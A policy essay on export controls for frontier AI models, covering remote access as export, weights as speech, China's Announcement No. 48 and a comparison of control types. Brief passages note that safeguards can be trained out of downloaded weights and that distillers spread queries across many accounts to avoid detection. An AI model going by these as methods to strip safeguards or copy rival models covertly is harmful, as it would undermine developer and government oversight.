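In one respect this goes further than the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, which would have required developers to send the government their test results but not their models. But that rule would have applied to every developer above a threshold, while these promises cover only one company and may not bind even that one, since a voluntary commitment carries no stated penalty. Commerce obtained the promises in return for lifting an order it had issued without giving reasons. An unnamed person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk defying the White House. Other developers may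 well share more as a result. They may also become more careful about what they tell officials or business partners about flaws in their models, since in this case a report about a flaw led to a shutdown within about a day.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law developed around things that cross a border. When someone in Paris uses a model that runs in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says that "what crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology." The legality of the June order depends largely on whether this access counts as an export.

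The government's strongest case concerns the weights themselves. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology. Giving a foreign employee in California access to them is very likely a deemed export. The 2025 control list entry, 4E091, supports this reading, since the E stands for technology. But a control on weights would affect only the few people who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

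For ordinary users, the government could argue that the model's answers are exports. American rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's explanation of how to build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. Because the user receives that explanation, the government would not need to prove that the user had received the model. However, most answers contain no such information, and the letter required a license for the models without naming any controlled item that their answers might reveal. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

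In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case as a broader argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument about the purpose of the law, but the rules control particular acts, such as sending or releasing an item, and using a model remotely may be neither.

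Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* collects the main arguments against the government:

- **The user does not see the technology.** In 2016 BIS explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.
- **BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.** It took this view in its 2009 and 2014 opinions on rented computing.
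- **Object code is exempt from the deemed export rule.** A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the compiled program, but BIS does not treat access to the compiled program as a release of the source code.
- **The letter relied on a rule about something else.** It cited a provision on military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet it covered every foreign national in the world.

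A spy can pose as a customer from any country, as Commerce could say in reply to the last point, and state-backed hackers have already used Claude under false pretenses. But a spy can also pose as an American, and the order left Anthropic free to serve Americans.

The government's best reply to the comparison with object code is that rivals can distill a model from its answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way, so it would be awkward for the company to claim that access transfers nothing. Still, a distilled model has different weights and only some of the original's abilities. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the argument could support a limit on bulk collection, but it is a much weaker reason to treat a single question as an export.

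Rozenshtein argues that the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that existing law did not traditionally cover remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. The November 2026 rule on rented computing supports the same inference, because BIS did not declare the rental itself an export.

Taken together, the arguments give quite different answers for different people:

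| Who gets access | What they receive | Case for calling it an export |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee who handles the weights | The technology itself | Strong |
| A foreign customer with ordinary questions | Answers with no controlled information | Weak |
| A foreign customer who gets instructions for a controlled item | Possibly controlled technology | Fairly strong for that answer |
| A foreign developer collecting answers to train a model | Some of the model's abilities, but not its weights | Uncertain |

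The Treasury Department might have had broader powers, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency law behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech raised this argument in a lawsuit against the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the question. The government had similarly relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing in the Bernstein case.

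### Are weights protected speech?

Requiring a license to publish model weights would raise a First Amendment question that requiring a license to use a hosted model mostly avoids. Supporters of open models argue that weights deserve the same protection that judges gave source code in the encryption cases.

The comparison between weights and source code is imperfect. People write source code and other people can read it, whereas a training program produces weights, and nobody can learn much by reading a list of a trillion numbers. The dissenting judge in Bernstein described source code as mainly a tool for operating a computer, a description that fits weights better than source code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study, test and criticize their work, which is a large part of the purpose of scientific publication. A court could protect the act of publishing weights even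 if it doubted that the weights themselves are speech.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This seems prudent. If a court later decided that weights were speech, it would probably strike down a system that let officials refuse a license without giving reasons or meeting a deadline, which was the main defect the appeals court found in the encryption rules. Clear criteria, a fixed time limit and quick access to a judge, none of which the June letter offered Anthropic, would also help developers whose models turned out not to be speech.

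### China's Announcement No. 48

In October 2026, China published its own plan for controlling exports of AI models, Announcement No. 48. It covers models that meet any one of three thresholds, but exempts online access and published weights. Exporters already have to file a registration form.

With these exemptions, the control would apply mainly to private transfers of unpublished weights, which is roughly what the American entry of 2025 covered. It would also exempt much of what Chinese developers now offer foreigners, since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Such a control does China little harm today, but it would matter more if leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. The registration form could also give officials an early view of who was sending what abroad.

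### What each kind of control could stop

Governments can intervene when a developer sends a model's weights to someone, when a customer uses the model, when a rival uses the model's answers to copy it, or before the developer publishes the weights. Governments need different information from the developer in each case.

| Control | What it could stop | What officials must learn from the developer |
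|---|---|---|
| License for closed weights | Deliberate transfers to foreign buyers, partners or data centers | Where every copy is, who can reach it and how the developer protects it |
| License for access | Open use by foreign customers | Who the customers are, who owns them and what they use the model for |
| Limits on distillation | Large-scale copying of abilities | Patterns across accounts, payments and questions |
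| Review before open release | Publication of a dangerous model | What the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards |

Requiring a license to export model weights fits existing law best and burdens the fewest people. It would be most useful when a developer wants to run its model in a foreign data center, because officials could require guards, encryption and limits on staff access as conditions of the license. But leading developers already guard their weights closely and have little interest in selling them. The greater danger is theft, which a license requirement would not prevent. A developer that kept its weights in the United States would also not need a license, so BIS would not learn about its model through licensing, even if the model were dangerous.

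Licensing access could keep a model from far more people, but it would be much more burdensome. The June order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 only because nobody could use it. A workable version would probably resemble the list of approved organizations that Commerce adopted two weeks later. That suits a specialized model like Mythos 5, which had few customers. Officials can't get users' nationalities from a developer that has never collected them. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the developer would have to collect identity documents from them, and a foreign intelligence service could still use a front company or a borrowed account.

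Distillation is hard to detect because each account may look ordinary. A developer that opens 2,000 accounts and asks 500 questions a day from each would collect a million answers a day, or 30 million in a month. A limit on each account low enough to stop this would also obstruct programmers whose software agents ask hundreds of questions a day, so the provider has to find the links between accounts instead. A rival could also spread its questions across several American models, so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. The government could help by collecting reports from all of them. Limits on distillation can slow a rival down, as they reportedly slowed Z.AI, but they do little against a hacker who wants to use the model now.

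An open-weight model can be controlled only before its release, because afterward the developer cannot recall the copies or see who uses them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if governments apply them at the right points. One possibility is an advance notice like the one Congress required for computer exports in 1997. A developer would send officials its test results a fixed number of days before publication and could publish unless they objected in time.

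For this to work, the tests must measure what the model can do without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. Filters like those on Fable 5 would not protect downloaded weights, since they run on the developer's servers. Officials would also need to compare the model with those already free to download. If it adds little to what foreign armies have, blocking it would hurt American researchers without improving security. A developer can supply the first results, but it benefits from finding that its model adds little, so the government would need its own testers.

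Even a perfect American review would not cover a model that a Chinese company publishes. The United States can influence such a release only indirectly, by limiting the chips and rented computing used to train the model or by making American models harder to distill.
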